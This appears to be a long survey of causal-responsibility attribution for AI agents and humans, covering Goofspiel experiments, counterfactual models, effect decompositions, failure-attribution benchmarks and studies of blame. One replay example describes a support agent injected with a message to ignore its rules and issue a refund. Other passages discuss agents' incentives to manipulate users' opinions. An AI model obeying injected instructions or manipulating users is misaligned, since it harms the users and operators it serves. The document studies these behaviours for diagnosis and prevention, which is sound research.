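The researchers tested the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. In each round, two teams of two play cards, and the team with the higher total wins a prize card. The researchers simulated 50 games for each hand size from four to eight cards, chose only games that one particular team failed to win, and looked for the actions by its two players that caused that result.

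The two players had six cards each, so they took 12 actions per game. In at least half of the games, Halpern's definition counted two or more of these actions as parts of causes when they should have been contingencies under the eligibility condition, and the but-for test did so for three or more. Most games had 13 or more causes, and Halpern's definition typically produced at least four causes that broke the minimality condition.

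The largest combined change in the two players' degrees of responsibility after correcting these violations ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method of calculating them. A total of 112% could mean, for example, that one player's degree rose by 0.56 and the other's fell by 0.56. These maximums don't show how much the degrees changed in a typical game. Enforcing minimality changed the Chockler-Halpern degrees in only 1 of 250 games. The researchers proposed the conditions themselves, so the experiment shows that the definitions often disagree, but the case for the new definition rests on the examples.

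Even with a single definition of cause, how researchers weight the causes can determine who looks more responsible. In one drawn game with five cards each, the first player had the larger share of responsibility when the researchers counted each distinct cause once. When they also counted the different cards that would have won the game and the contingencies involved, the second player had the larger share.

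### Faster computation

Halpern proved that deciding whether even a single choice is a cause is NP-complete under the 2015 definition, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Triantafyllou and colleagues tried every combination of up to four changed actions, which is feasible only in small games.

*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search to find minimal sets of changes to actors' choices that would alter the outcome. The search mostly explores promising branches, each of which specifies a time step, an actor and a replacement action. Once it finds a set of changes that would alter the outcome, it skips all larger sets containing those changes, because they can't be minimal.

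The tests covered Goofspiel and two other card games, Euchre and Spades. In Euchre with ten cards each, an exhaustive search of one game could take more than 10 billion simulated steps. The new method found the exact degrees in at most 420,000 steps, about 24,000 times fewer. In the other games, it almost always reached the best known answer.

Those results assume that the analyst knows the noise in each game, such as the random part of the opponents' choices. When the researchers had to infer it, they drew ten plausible settings per game and averaged the results. The estimates were within 0.25 of the correct degrees in more than 75% of runs. An error of 0.25 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, and more computing might not reduce it, because the record of a game may not contain enough information about the noise.

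### Different causal models fit the same data

The main objection to all these measures is that the data rarely determine the causal model. The two populations of phone calls described earlier have identical success rates, but the chance that both acts were necessary for a joint success is 22% in A and 44% in B.

Triantafyllou and colleagues responded by assuming a particular kind of model, the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). It gives each possible next state $s$ a score, and the state with the highest score occurs:

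$$S = \arg\max_s \big\{\log p(s) + g_s\big\}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ after the chosen action, and $g_s$ is random noise. To work out what a different action would have led to, the analyst changes the probabilities but keeps noise values that fit what happened.

The model satisfies counterfactual stability, the assumption that a different action can change the result from $i$ to $j$ only if it multiplies the probability of $j$ by more than that of $i$. In the phone repair, an act that raises the chance of success therefore never breaks a phone that would otherwise have worked. The table uses the original success rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 to show what each assumption implies about a successful call in which both parties acted.

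| Assumption | Chance the agent's act was necessary | Chance both acts were necessary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44–56% | 11–56% |
| Counterfactual stability | 44% | 22–44% |
| Gumbel-max model | 44% | 44% |

Assuming stability is enough to determine whether the agent's act was necessary, but not whether both acts were. The Gumbel-max model gives an exact answer to the second question because it implies population B, but the data do not favour B over A. The stability assumption can also be false, for instance if resetting the line helps most customers but disconnects a few.

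An analyst can instead report the whole range of probabilities. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derived formulas for the highest and lowest probabilities across all compatible models. In one small example, a different choice would normally lead to one state with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.6. Once the analyst accounts for what actually happened, each probability could be anything from 0 to 1, whereas the Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 and 0.65.

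Lally and colleagues find the 0.65 implausible because the second state could have occurred in the real run but didn't, which gives no reason to think it more likely. They therefore add an assumption they call counterfactual monotonicity, under which observing an outcome in the real run can't lower its probability in the altered run, and failing to observe an outcome that was possible in the real run can't raise its probability. Together with stability, this gives exactly 0.4 and 0.6. The assumption is reasonable, but the data can't confirm it.

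*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), by the same researchers, also allows for errors in the estimated probabilities. In a simulated grid, the researchers estimated how well the best policy would have scored in runs where a worse one had acted. With 10,000 simulated paths to learn from, the average range was 183 to 398. With a million it was 241 to 389, and with the true probabilities still 249 to 387. The remaining width comes from not knowing the causal model, so more data of the same kind can't remove it.

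They also searched for the smallest number of action changes that would have raised the expected score to a chosen level under every compatible model, which they describe as a robust counterpart of actual causes. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated this number. Since degrees of responsibility fall as the number of required changes rises, underestimating it would tend to make an actor look more responsible than the evidence supports. The number also depends on the score level chosen. In one disastrous run on the grid, changing one action would usually have kept the agent out of a fire, but giving the agent a good chance of reaching the goal took two changes.

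Responsibility can also be assigned without reconstructing the particular event. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate how much each actor's strategy raised the probability of a bad outcome, assuming that everyone else did their best to prevent it, and average the results with the Shapley value. In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The first car's degree of responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first was better able to prevent the crash. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

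This calculation uses only the probabilities, so it would give the same answer for Populations A and B. But it doesn't show whether the second car would have stopped on the day of the crash, which is what an accident investigator may need to know.

Applying the definition by Triantafyllou and colleagues requires knowing every actor's policy as well as the probabilities of the environment, and they assumed that they knew both. A phone company might be able to rerun its own agent but not the customer. To decide whether a customer's action belongs to the cause or the contingency, the company would have to know what the customer saw on the phone and how they would have reacted to a different message.

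## How much of an action's effect passes through the other actor?

Suppose the customer in the phone repair switches off airplane mode only if the agent asks. When the agent enables roaming and asks, mobile data works 90% of the time. If the agent did neither, the customer would leave airplane mode on, and the rate would be 10%. The agent's actions therefore raise the rate by 80 percentage points, some of which come from the change to the database and some from the customer's response.

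To separate the two, we can imagine mixed cases in which the customer's behaviour doesn't match what the agent did to the database.

| Roaming | The customer behaves as if the agent had | Chance that mobile data works |
|---|---|---|
| on | asked | 0.9 |
| on | said nothing | 0.3 |
| off | asked | 0.5 |
| off | said nothing | 0.1 |

Changing only the customer's behaviour lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.3, an effect of −0.6. Changing only the roaming setting lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5, an effect of −0.4. The two effects add up to −1.0, although removing the agent's whole contribution lowers the chance by only 0.8. As with difference rewards, both effects include the joint gain of 0.2.

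### Splitting the total effect

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) prove a formula whose parts do add up. Let $a$ be the action an agent took and $a'$ an alternative, here doing nothing. Let $Y(x,z)$ be the expected outcome if the environment responds to action $x$ but everyone later chooses as they would have after action $z$.

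| Effect | What changes | Definition | Phone repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | everything | $Y(a',a') - Y(a,a)$ | $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$ |
| Agent-specific | only the actors' later choices | $Y(a,a') - Y(a,a)$ | $0.3 - 0.9 = -0.6$ |
| State-specific | only the environment's response | $Y(a',a) - Y(a,a)$ | $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$ |
| Reverse state-specific | the environment's response, changed back | $Y(a,a') - Y(a',a')$ | $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ |

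The last effect starts from the call in which the agent did nothing, and measures what turning roaming on would add if the customer still did nothing. The theorem is

$$\text{total} = \text{agent-specific} - \text{reverse state-specific}$$

or $-0.8 = -0.6 - 0.2$. The proof takes one line, because $Y(a,a')$ appears in both terms on the right and cancels out.

A second split also adds up. It starts with the state-specific effect of −0.4 and subtracts what the customer's act would add with roaming off, which is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, to give the same total of −0.8. By the first method 75% of the effect passes through the customer, and by the second only 50% does, so a percentage of this kind means little unless we know which method produced it. The difference between the two results is the joint gain, which the theorem assigns to the actors.

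### A clinician, an AI and a patient

Triantafyllou and colleagues applied the theorem to a simulated intensive care patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends some combination of antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and a simulated clinician accepts or overrides it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

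In one failed run, the clinician accepted antibiotics and ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors instead of ventilation, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of succeeding. Of the override's effect, 45.6% passes through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and 54.4% through the patient's state.

They then use the Shapley value to divide the first part between the two actors. For each group of actors, the calculation uses the effect that occurs when only that group's later choices change. Their figures imply that 26.5% of the total effect passes through the AI's later recommendations and 19.1% through the clinician's own later decisions.

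The researchers suggest using such figures to assign blame. A clinician should perhaps foresee how a drug will affect the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will then respond. On that view, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for not overriding the AI, with only the AI's share excluded. Being unable to foresee the AI's response is a sensible reason to reduce someone's blame, but the exact figure depends on assigning the joint gain to the actors. A clinician who had used the same AI for years might also have foreseen its response.

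The split can also change how we judge the AI. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, point out that a different recommendation might have saved a patient only because the clinician would have reacted differently, not because the treatment was better. They looked at alternative AI actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even when the simulated clinician's trust in the AI was fairly high (0.6 on their scale), close to 40% of these actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of teams of language-model agents, argues more generally that attribution should follow an action's influence through the other agents rather than simply match a local action to an outcome.

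### A planner and two robots

In a second experiment, a language model acted as planner for two simulated robots that collected coloured objects and delivered them for a reward. In the original run, both robots picked up pink objects, as the planner had instructed. Triantafyllou and colleagues then forced the second robot to pick up a green object instead, and the planner responded by sending it to the green destination. In one replay, the team's reward rose from 183.2 to 199.0, because the reduction in penalties along the way was larger than the loss from delivering a less valuable object.

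The Shapley value assigned the second robot all of the effect that passed through the actors. The first robot got none because it behaved as before. The planner also got none, although it had changed its instruction and the second robot had followed it. The planner can't move anything itself, so its new instruction has no effect if the second robot's moves are held fixed, and adds nothing further if they change, because the changed moves already reflect it.

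The researchers also reversed the experiment, forcing the planner to tell the second robot to pick up the green object. The total effect was the same, but this time all of it passed through the second robot's response and none directly through the environment.

The share of an effect attributed to an actor that only gives instructions therefore depends on whose action we analyze. The planner's instruction accounts for the whole effect if we start there, but if we start with the robot's choice, the planner's share is zero because none of that choice's effect passes through the planner. Both results are correct, but an auditor who reported only the second would miss the planner's influence.

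### Counting the safe options that remain

Another approach avoids the question of how anyone would have reacted. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, hold an actor responsible to the extent that it narrows other actors' safe options. If $n_j$ is the number of moves that actor $j$ can make without a collision, actor $i$'s responsibility towards $j$ is

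$$\text{FeAR}_{i,j} = \frac{n_j(\text{if } i \text{ takes its default action}) - n_j(\text{given } i\text{'s actual action})}{n_j(\text{if } i \text{ takes its default action})}$$

The default, called the *move de rigueur*, is whatever the rules or customs of the road prescribe. A score of 1 means that $i$ has left $j$ no safe move, and a negative score means that $i$ has made room for $j$.

In one example, two cars are on a narrow lane divided into cells. The default is to stay put, which leaves the car on the left with four safe moves.

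| What the car on the right does | Safe moves left for the other car | Score |
|---|---|---|
| stays put | 4 | 0 |
| moves one cell closer | 3 | 0.25 |
| moves one cell away | 5 | −0.25 |

If the car on the left also moves one cell closer, the two collide. The left car's move reduces the right car's safe moves from six to five, a score of 0.17. The right car scores higher because it removes one safe move from a car that had fewer to begin with.

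The scores depend heavily on the default. If the rule were that cars should keep moving one cell to the right, the left car's move would be the default and would score 0. If the rule were that they should move two cells, the same move would leave the other car more room than expected and score −0.25. A regulator would therefore have to agree on the default before anyone could use the scores to settle a dispute.

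*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2025) extended the measure to continuous movement. In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of the pedestrian's safe ways to speed up, slow down or turn, so it scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down to make room and scores −0.1. The robot would score 0.3 whatever the pedestrian did next, so an investigator needs no model of the pedestrian's reaction. But the measure covers only a short period and ignores what happened before it. If an automated car drifts towards a barrier and then hands over control, a score for the final second would miss the drift.

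The measure also fails when two actors block the same options. If two cars accelerate towards a third from opposite sides and each leaves it no safe move, each scores 0, because the other would have trapped the third car anyway. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) solves this by replacing the actions of a whole group with their defaults. In a simulated crossing with one robot and seven pedestrians, the robot restricted three pedestrians according to the individual scores, but helped restrict all seven according to the group scores. As with the Shapley value, the number of groups grows quickly with the number of actors, although the method can skip some.

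### An agent that acts through a person

A measure that counts the other actor's remaining options detects constraint but not persuasion. If a support agent persuades a customer to erase their phone, the agent scores 0 because the customer still had every option, including refusing. It would score above 0 if it locked the customer's account until they complied.

The decomposition detects persuasion if the analysis starts with the agent's message, because all of the message's effect then passes through the customer. But all of the effect also passes through the customer when the agent correctly tells them to reseat a SIM card, so the percentage can't be used to tell whether the agent informed, pressured or deceived the customer. A share of 100% also doesn't make the customer fully responsible, since there would have been no effect without the message.

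A designer can use the same idea to discourage manipulation during training. *Agent Incentives* (2021) considers a system that chooses posts to get clicks. The system has an incentive to change the user's opinions because this can get it more clicks. The paper's remedy is to reward the system for the clicks the user would have made with their *original* opinions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The designer marks part of the state, such as a user's preferences, as "delicate" and calculates the reward as if that part had developed as it would have after a default action.

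This would be too blunt for the phone repair if the designer marked everything the customer does as delicate. With doing nothing as the default, enabling roaming would earn $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$, and asking the customer to switch off airplane mode would earn nothing. This would remove the agent's reason to manipulate the customer, but also its reason to help them. To avoid this, the designer would need to mark only the customer's preferences or trust as delicate, which requires a model that separates these from the customer's practical knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that an agent without an incentive to change someone's preferences may still change them as a side effect, so their method is safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm.

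### What would the customer have done unprompted?

The −0.6 at the beginning holds only if the customer would never have switched off airplane mode without being asked. The table shows what happens if some customers would have done it anyway. Every row has the same transcripts, in which the agent asks and the customer complies.

| Customers who would have acted unprompted | Total effect of removing the agent's part | Effect through the customer | Share through the customer |
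|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.8 | −0.6 | 75% |
| half | −0.6 | −0.3 | 50% |
| all | −0.4 | 0 | 0% |

The phone company could find out which row is right by having the agent enable roaming without making the request in a random sample of calls. This works because the repair is short and the agent's two acts can be separated. The result would be an average, so the company still wouldn't know what a particular customer would have done.

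In longer interactions, even unlimited experiments may not isolate the effect that passes through later decisions. In the sepsis case, the clinician would have to react to a patient who had received vasopressors while treating one who had received ventilation. No hospital could arrange this, because the clinician responds to the patient who is actually there. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that experiments can't generally identify such effects beyond a single step, as do Triantafyllou and colleagues.

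Triantafyllou and colleagues fill the gap with an assumption called noise monotonicity. It requires that the possible results at each step can be ordered so that, if one random draw gives a higher result than another in one situation, it never gives a lower result than the other in a different situation. They tested the assumption with six simulated agents moving through a network. The estimated effects were still reasonably accurate when the agents' estimated chances of acting randomly were off by no more than 0.05, but assuming the wrong ordering could cause large errors. The sepsis results followed the same pattern under five other orderings, which is reassuring. However, the clinician in that simulation was a program whose policy the researchers knew.

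*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that resamples one step of an AI agent's run under the same policy and measures how the outcomes change. A company can't do this with a customer, so it has to rely on a model fitted to other customers.

With such a model, differences between customers can easily look like effects of what the customers did. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, attributes 32.6% of one effect on the quality of people's work to a change in document length. This is valid only if nothing unmeasured influenced both length and quality, an assumption the researchers call strong. In support calls, customers who are good with phones may be more likely both to follow the agent's instructions and to fix whatever else is wrong. Comparing customers who followed the instructions with customers who didn't would then exaggerate the effect of the agent's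 instructions.

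## Can logs show which agent caused a failure?

When a team of language-model agents fails, the developer often has to work out what went wrong from a log of their messages and actions. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) examines whether a language model could do this instead. In this task, called automated failure attribution, the model is given the log of a failed run and has to name the responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive mistake.

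Under their definition, a mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, assuming the earlier steps stay the same and the agents act correctly afterwards. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive one.

Taken literally, this definition can pick out a harmless mistake. Suppose one agent misspells a customer's name at step 2 and another refunds the wrong order at step 9. If we correct the spelling and assume that everything afterwards goes right, the refund is correct too, so under the definition the misspelling is the decisive mistake. In practice the annotators looked for the most serious mistakes, which takes judgment.

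### The first results

Who&When, a dataset by Zhang and colleagues, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. One system, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents. An algorithm assembled the others to answer particular questions, many of which required web research.

Three experts divided the logs between them and marked the 15 to 30% of their answers that they were unsure about. They discussed these until they all agreed, then checked each other's work. The annotation took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure.

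Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of prompting GPT-4o:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops when it finds a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on.

GPT-4o was best at finding the agent that caused a failure when it read the whole log at once, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It was best at finding the step that caused the failure when it went through the log step by step, but its average accuracy was only 14.2%, barely better than the roughly 12% expected from guessing.

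### What had improved by 2026

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on part of the same data. The table shows the best accuracy in each column from any model or prompt. The short logs come from the automatically assembled teams and the long ones from Magentic-One.

| | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
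|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 54.3% | 25.5% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Newer models, 2026 | 66.7% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The newer models simply read the logs and answered, so most of the gain probably comes from the models themselves. But the last row covers only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so 39.3% of the long logs is just 11. The data have also been public since 2025, so the answers may have been in some models' training data.

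Some higher scores come from easier tests. The method in *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (2026) selected about two steps per log, and the labelled step was among them in 80% of 30 short logs.

Logs that include each agent's inputs also help. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. If an agent reports that a file contains no dates, we can't tell whether it misread the file or received only half of it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed for this reason. They collected 220 new failures with complete inputs. Their best method that only read logs identified the right step in 30% of cases when given the full record and 17% when given only outputs. It identified the right agent in 66% and 54% of cases, respectively.

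### Rerunning from one step

A model that reads a log has to guess what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Replay methods try to find out by running the agents again. *Causal Agent Replay*, the software mentioned earlier, does this as follows:

1. Restore everything the agent had seen just before a chosen step.
2. Keep the earlier actions and have the same model choose that step's action again.
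3. Let the run continue to the end and record the outcome.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the share of bad outcomes with the original result.

In the paper's example, a support agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose the agent obeys the message half the time, and the refund and confirmation follow automatically from the decision.

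| Rerun from | Bad outcomes | Change from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 50% | −50 points |
| Deciding to refund | 50% | −50 points |
| Issuing the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order seems to matter as much as the decision to refund, because when the agent is rerun from that first step, it makes every later choice again and has another chance to decide correctly. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore selects the *latest* step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, which it calls the point of commitment. Here that is the decision to refund.

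The selected step can depend on the number of reruns. If the agent had a 5% chance of noticing its mistake before issuing the refund, a few reruns would probably include no case where it did, but thousands would, and the point of commitment would move one step later.

The rule also selects only one step when two are jointly responsible. In one of the paper's tests, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, each of which happens 30% of the time. Rerunning from the first step redraws both, which cuts the chance of a bad outcome from 100% to 9%. Rerunning from the second redraws only that step, which cuts the chance to 30%. These effects of 91 and 70 points add up to more than the 91 points there are to explain, and the rule would select only the second step. For such cases the software estimates Shapley values, which divide the total effect between the steps. The estimates were 0.44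 and 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.455 for each step.

These tests used artificial models with known causes and simulated tools. They show that the calculation works, but not how often the software finds the right step in real failures.

### Replacing an action instead of repeating it

Resampling can't detect a mistake that the agent always makes. If the support agent always obeyed the message, every rerun would end in a refund and no step would appear to have any effect. AgenTracer, a system from 2025, replaces actions with correct ones, so it could still identify the decision to refund. Resampling shows whether this agent might easily have acted otherwise, while replacement shows whether a better action would have saved the run.

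AgenTracer uses replay only to prepare training data. Its developers combined replays with deliberately planted errors and trained a small model to locate failures, according to *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026). Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed larger models on Who&When.

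*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows a risk of training on planted errors, using Who&When Pro, a newer dataset of runs with such errors. In the two systems that recorded the agents' reasoning, a simple classifier that saw only one step at a time found the planted error in 95 to 100% of runs. In one of these systems, the reasoning also stopped after the planted error. Models trained on that system's labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps. They didn't test AgenTracer, so we don't know whether it has the same weakness.

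*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, the February 2026 paper cited earlier for its definition of a decisive error, instead turns the log into a causal graph. The graph can help a developer trace a wrong refund back to the message it relied on. But a log shows at most that information passed from one step to another. A rerun can test whether the outcome would have been different without that information.

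### How far to trust a rerun

A rerun is informative only if it starts from the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. Restored copies of a state always behaved like one another, so a check that compared only the copies would have passed. But the copies diverged from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. The differences never changed the final result in this test, which involved no language model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that none of the replay methods they reviewed, including *Causal Agent Replay*, reports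 how closely its reruns match the original.

A failed run may succeed on a second attempt by chance. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, had 13 models each choose a step to correct in 62 failed runs of a simulated retailer's back office. They let the original agent continue five times after the correction, and five times after repeating its original action at the same step. They scored the diagnosis by the difference between the two success rates. The comparison is needed because agents that repeated their original action at a random step still succeeded 27.7% of the time. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons.

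### Is there a single culprit?

The answer depends partly on how responsibility is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the first agent is responsible because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable, which makes the checker responsible. A model could therefore read the log perfectly and still be marked wrong on one of the two benchmarks.

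Experts also disagree when they use the same instructions. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These figures imply that when one expert marked a step, a given colleague also marked it only about 48% of the time. Because the experts could mark several steps per log, the 48% figure overstates how much they would disagree about the main culprit. Chen and colleagues' annotators each named a single culprit and agreed moderately well, scoring 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

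In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are. When they combined several answers from a model and compared the resulting ranking of steps with the experts', most models did far better than chance. Their criticism of scoring against a single label is fair, but agreement with experts doesn't show that either the experts or the models found the cause.

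Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, using reruns of a single coding agent. They took 47 failed runs and restarted the agent from many points in each, about 331 times per run, to estimate its chance of success $V_t$ after each step $t$. A step's share of responsibility is the drop in that chance, divided by the chance at the start:

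$$\rho_t = \frac{V_{t-1} - V_t}{V_0}$$

If the chance of success drops from 0.6 to 0.55, then to 0.05, then to 0, the second step has 83% of the responsibility. If it drops from 0.6 to 0.45, 0.3, 0.15 and then 0, the four steps share responsibility equally, at 25% each. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the drop.

Four language models had also read the failed runs and named the step they judged to be the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers matched the step with the largest drop. The researchers measured the drop at 95 of the steps the models named and found none at 64 of them. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested. Some small drops probably went undetected, since many of these estimates came from only 16 reruns before and after the step.

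The reruns are also an imperfect standard. When Shen and colleagues repeatedly simulated their whole procedure, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. A low score for exact steps can therefore result from a bad diagnosis, an uncertain label or a failure that built up gradually.

Different corrections can also fix the same failed run. In one failure that Canale and Soulis studied, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, which led to success in four or five of five reruns. Two others had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which worked three times out of five. Repeating the original action worked once in five attempts at step 43 and never at step 34. A benchmark that accepts only one step as correct would mark one of these useful diagnoses as wrong.

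Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failures on τ-bench, the older customer-service test, and looked for an agent action that had made the correct result unreachable. They found one in only 66 cases. In most of the others, the agent had stopped while the task could still be completed. By convention, the label then goes to the step where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. A rule that always names the last step was correct for 67 to 96% of failures, depending on the data, but its accuracy fell to near chance on failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by replay. An accuracy score therefore means little unless we know how well this rule would have done on the same failures.

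### When one of the actors is a person

All of these reruns used software that the researchers could restart. With a real customer, the company can rerun the agent only up to its next message and then has to predict the reply.

One way around this is to keep the customer's recorded messages unchanged, as *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) does when it estimates the effect of an assistant's turns. This works best when the user would have written much the same thing anyway. In the phone repair, if we remove the agent's request to switch off airplane mode, the recorded reply "done, it's off" no longer makes sense. Keeping that reply would also credit the customer with an act that the agent may have prompted.

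Replacing the customer with a language model allows complete reruns, but the results may depend on which model is used. Naagarajan and Streif tested a monitor that detected failures by comparing each run's text with that of successful runs. With GPT-4o as the customer, the monitor ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one 80.5% of the time. With a different model as the customer, this fell to 54.7%, where 50% is chance. The monitor only had to detect failures, but explanations based on the same text could be just as sensitive to the choice of customer model.

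A person's actions are also often missing from the log. Suppose the customer switches off airplane mode, then accidentally switches it back on while the agent is checking the account. The log would show that the agent gave a correct instruction, the customer replied truthfully and the phone still didn't work. Even a complete record of the agent's inputs, like the one Chen and colleagues collected, wouldn't show the customer's mistake, because the agent never learned of it.

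A language model asked to find the mistake may well name one anyway. When Shen and colleagues included ten successful runs without saying which they were, two of the four models reported a mistake in eight of the ten, although they could answer that there was none. In the phone call, a model that named a mistake would have to pick a logged step, but the log doesn't include the act that caused the failure.

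## Whom do people and courts hold responsible when control is shared?

People blame each other for joint failures without building a causal model or rerunning the events. A jury has to reach a verdict even if the act that mattered is missing from the log, and a driver who narrowly misses a motorcyclist immediately forms an opinion about who was at fault.

### Blame when both drivers make a mistake

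In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. Each car has a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and can override it, and either driver can be a human or a machine. A human driver with a machine monitor resembles an emergency safety system, and a machine driver with a human monitor resembles Tesla's Autopilot. Cars with two human drivers or two machine drivers were included for comparison.

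In some of the stories, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into the pedestrian. People blamed the driver who made the mistake more than the other driver, by about 63 points on a 100-point scale in the first study. It made no significant difference whether the driver who erred was a human or a machine.

In the other stories, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to override. Both have now made a mistake, and people blamed the machine less than the human. The table shows average ratings from the second study, which combined blame with causal responsibility, and the car with its manufacturer. (The human ratings are calculated from the study's regression results.)

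| Arrangement | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human drives, machine monitors | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine drives, human monitors | 70.2 | 59.5 |

A fully autonomous car that made the same mistake scored 75.6, so the machine got less blame when a human was also at fault. Participants rated the human and machine drivers as equally competent, so lower expectations of machines don't explain the difference. The difference disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

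Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient on manufacturers and suggest federal safety rules may be needed instead. They point to the first fatal Autopilot crash, in 2016, when neither the car nor the driver braked for a truck. Press reports focused on a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this.

Some of the drop in blame may be reasonable, though. In the first study, a machine driver received a blame rating of 57.2 with a human monitor and 68.0 with a machine monitor. When both drivers are machines, people may assume that one company is responsible for both mistakes, and the ratings include blame for the company.

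### Predicting who gets the blame

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024) studied how people arrive at such ratings. They showed 50 people 16 animated commutes in which a person and an AI share a car and arrive too late. The person has information about road closures and the AI has information about where the traffic jams are, but neither has information about accidents. At some point the AI asks who should drive the rest of the way, and the person decides.

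Their model predicts the person's responsibility from two quantities:

$$r = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 e + \alpha_3 p + \alpha_4 e p$$

Here $e$ is how likely the person was to make the other choice, given what they knew, and $p$ is the chance that the other choice would have got them to work on time. The researchers fitted the four $\alpha$ values to the participants' ratings.

Across commutes, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with participants' average ratings of the person's responsibility, compared with 0.38 for a simpler model that only counted how long the person had driven. For the AI's responsibility, time at the wheel was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.64 for a counterfactual model, although ratings of the AI didn't vary much.

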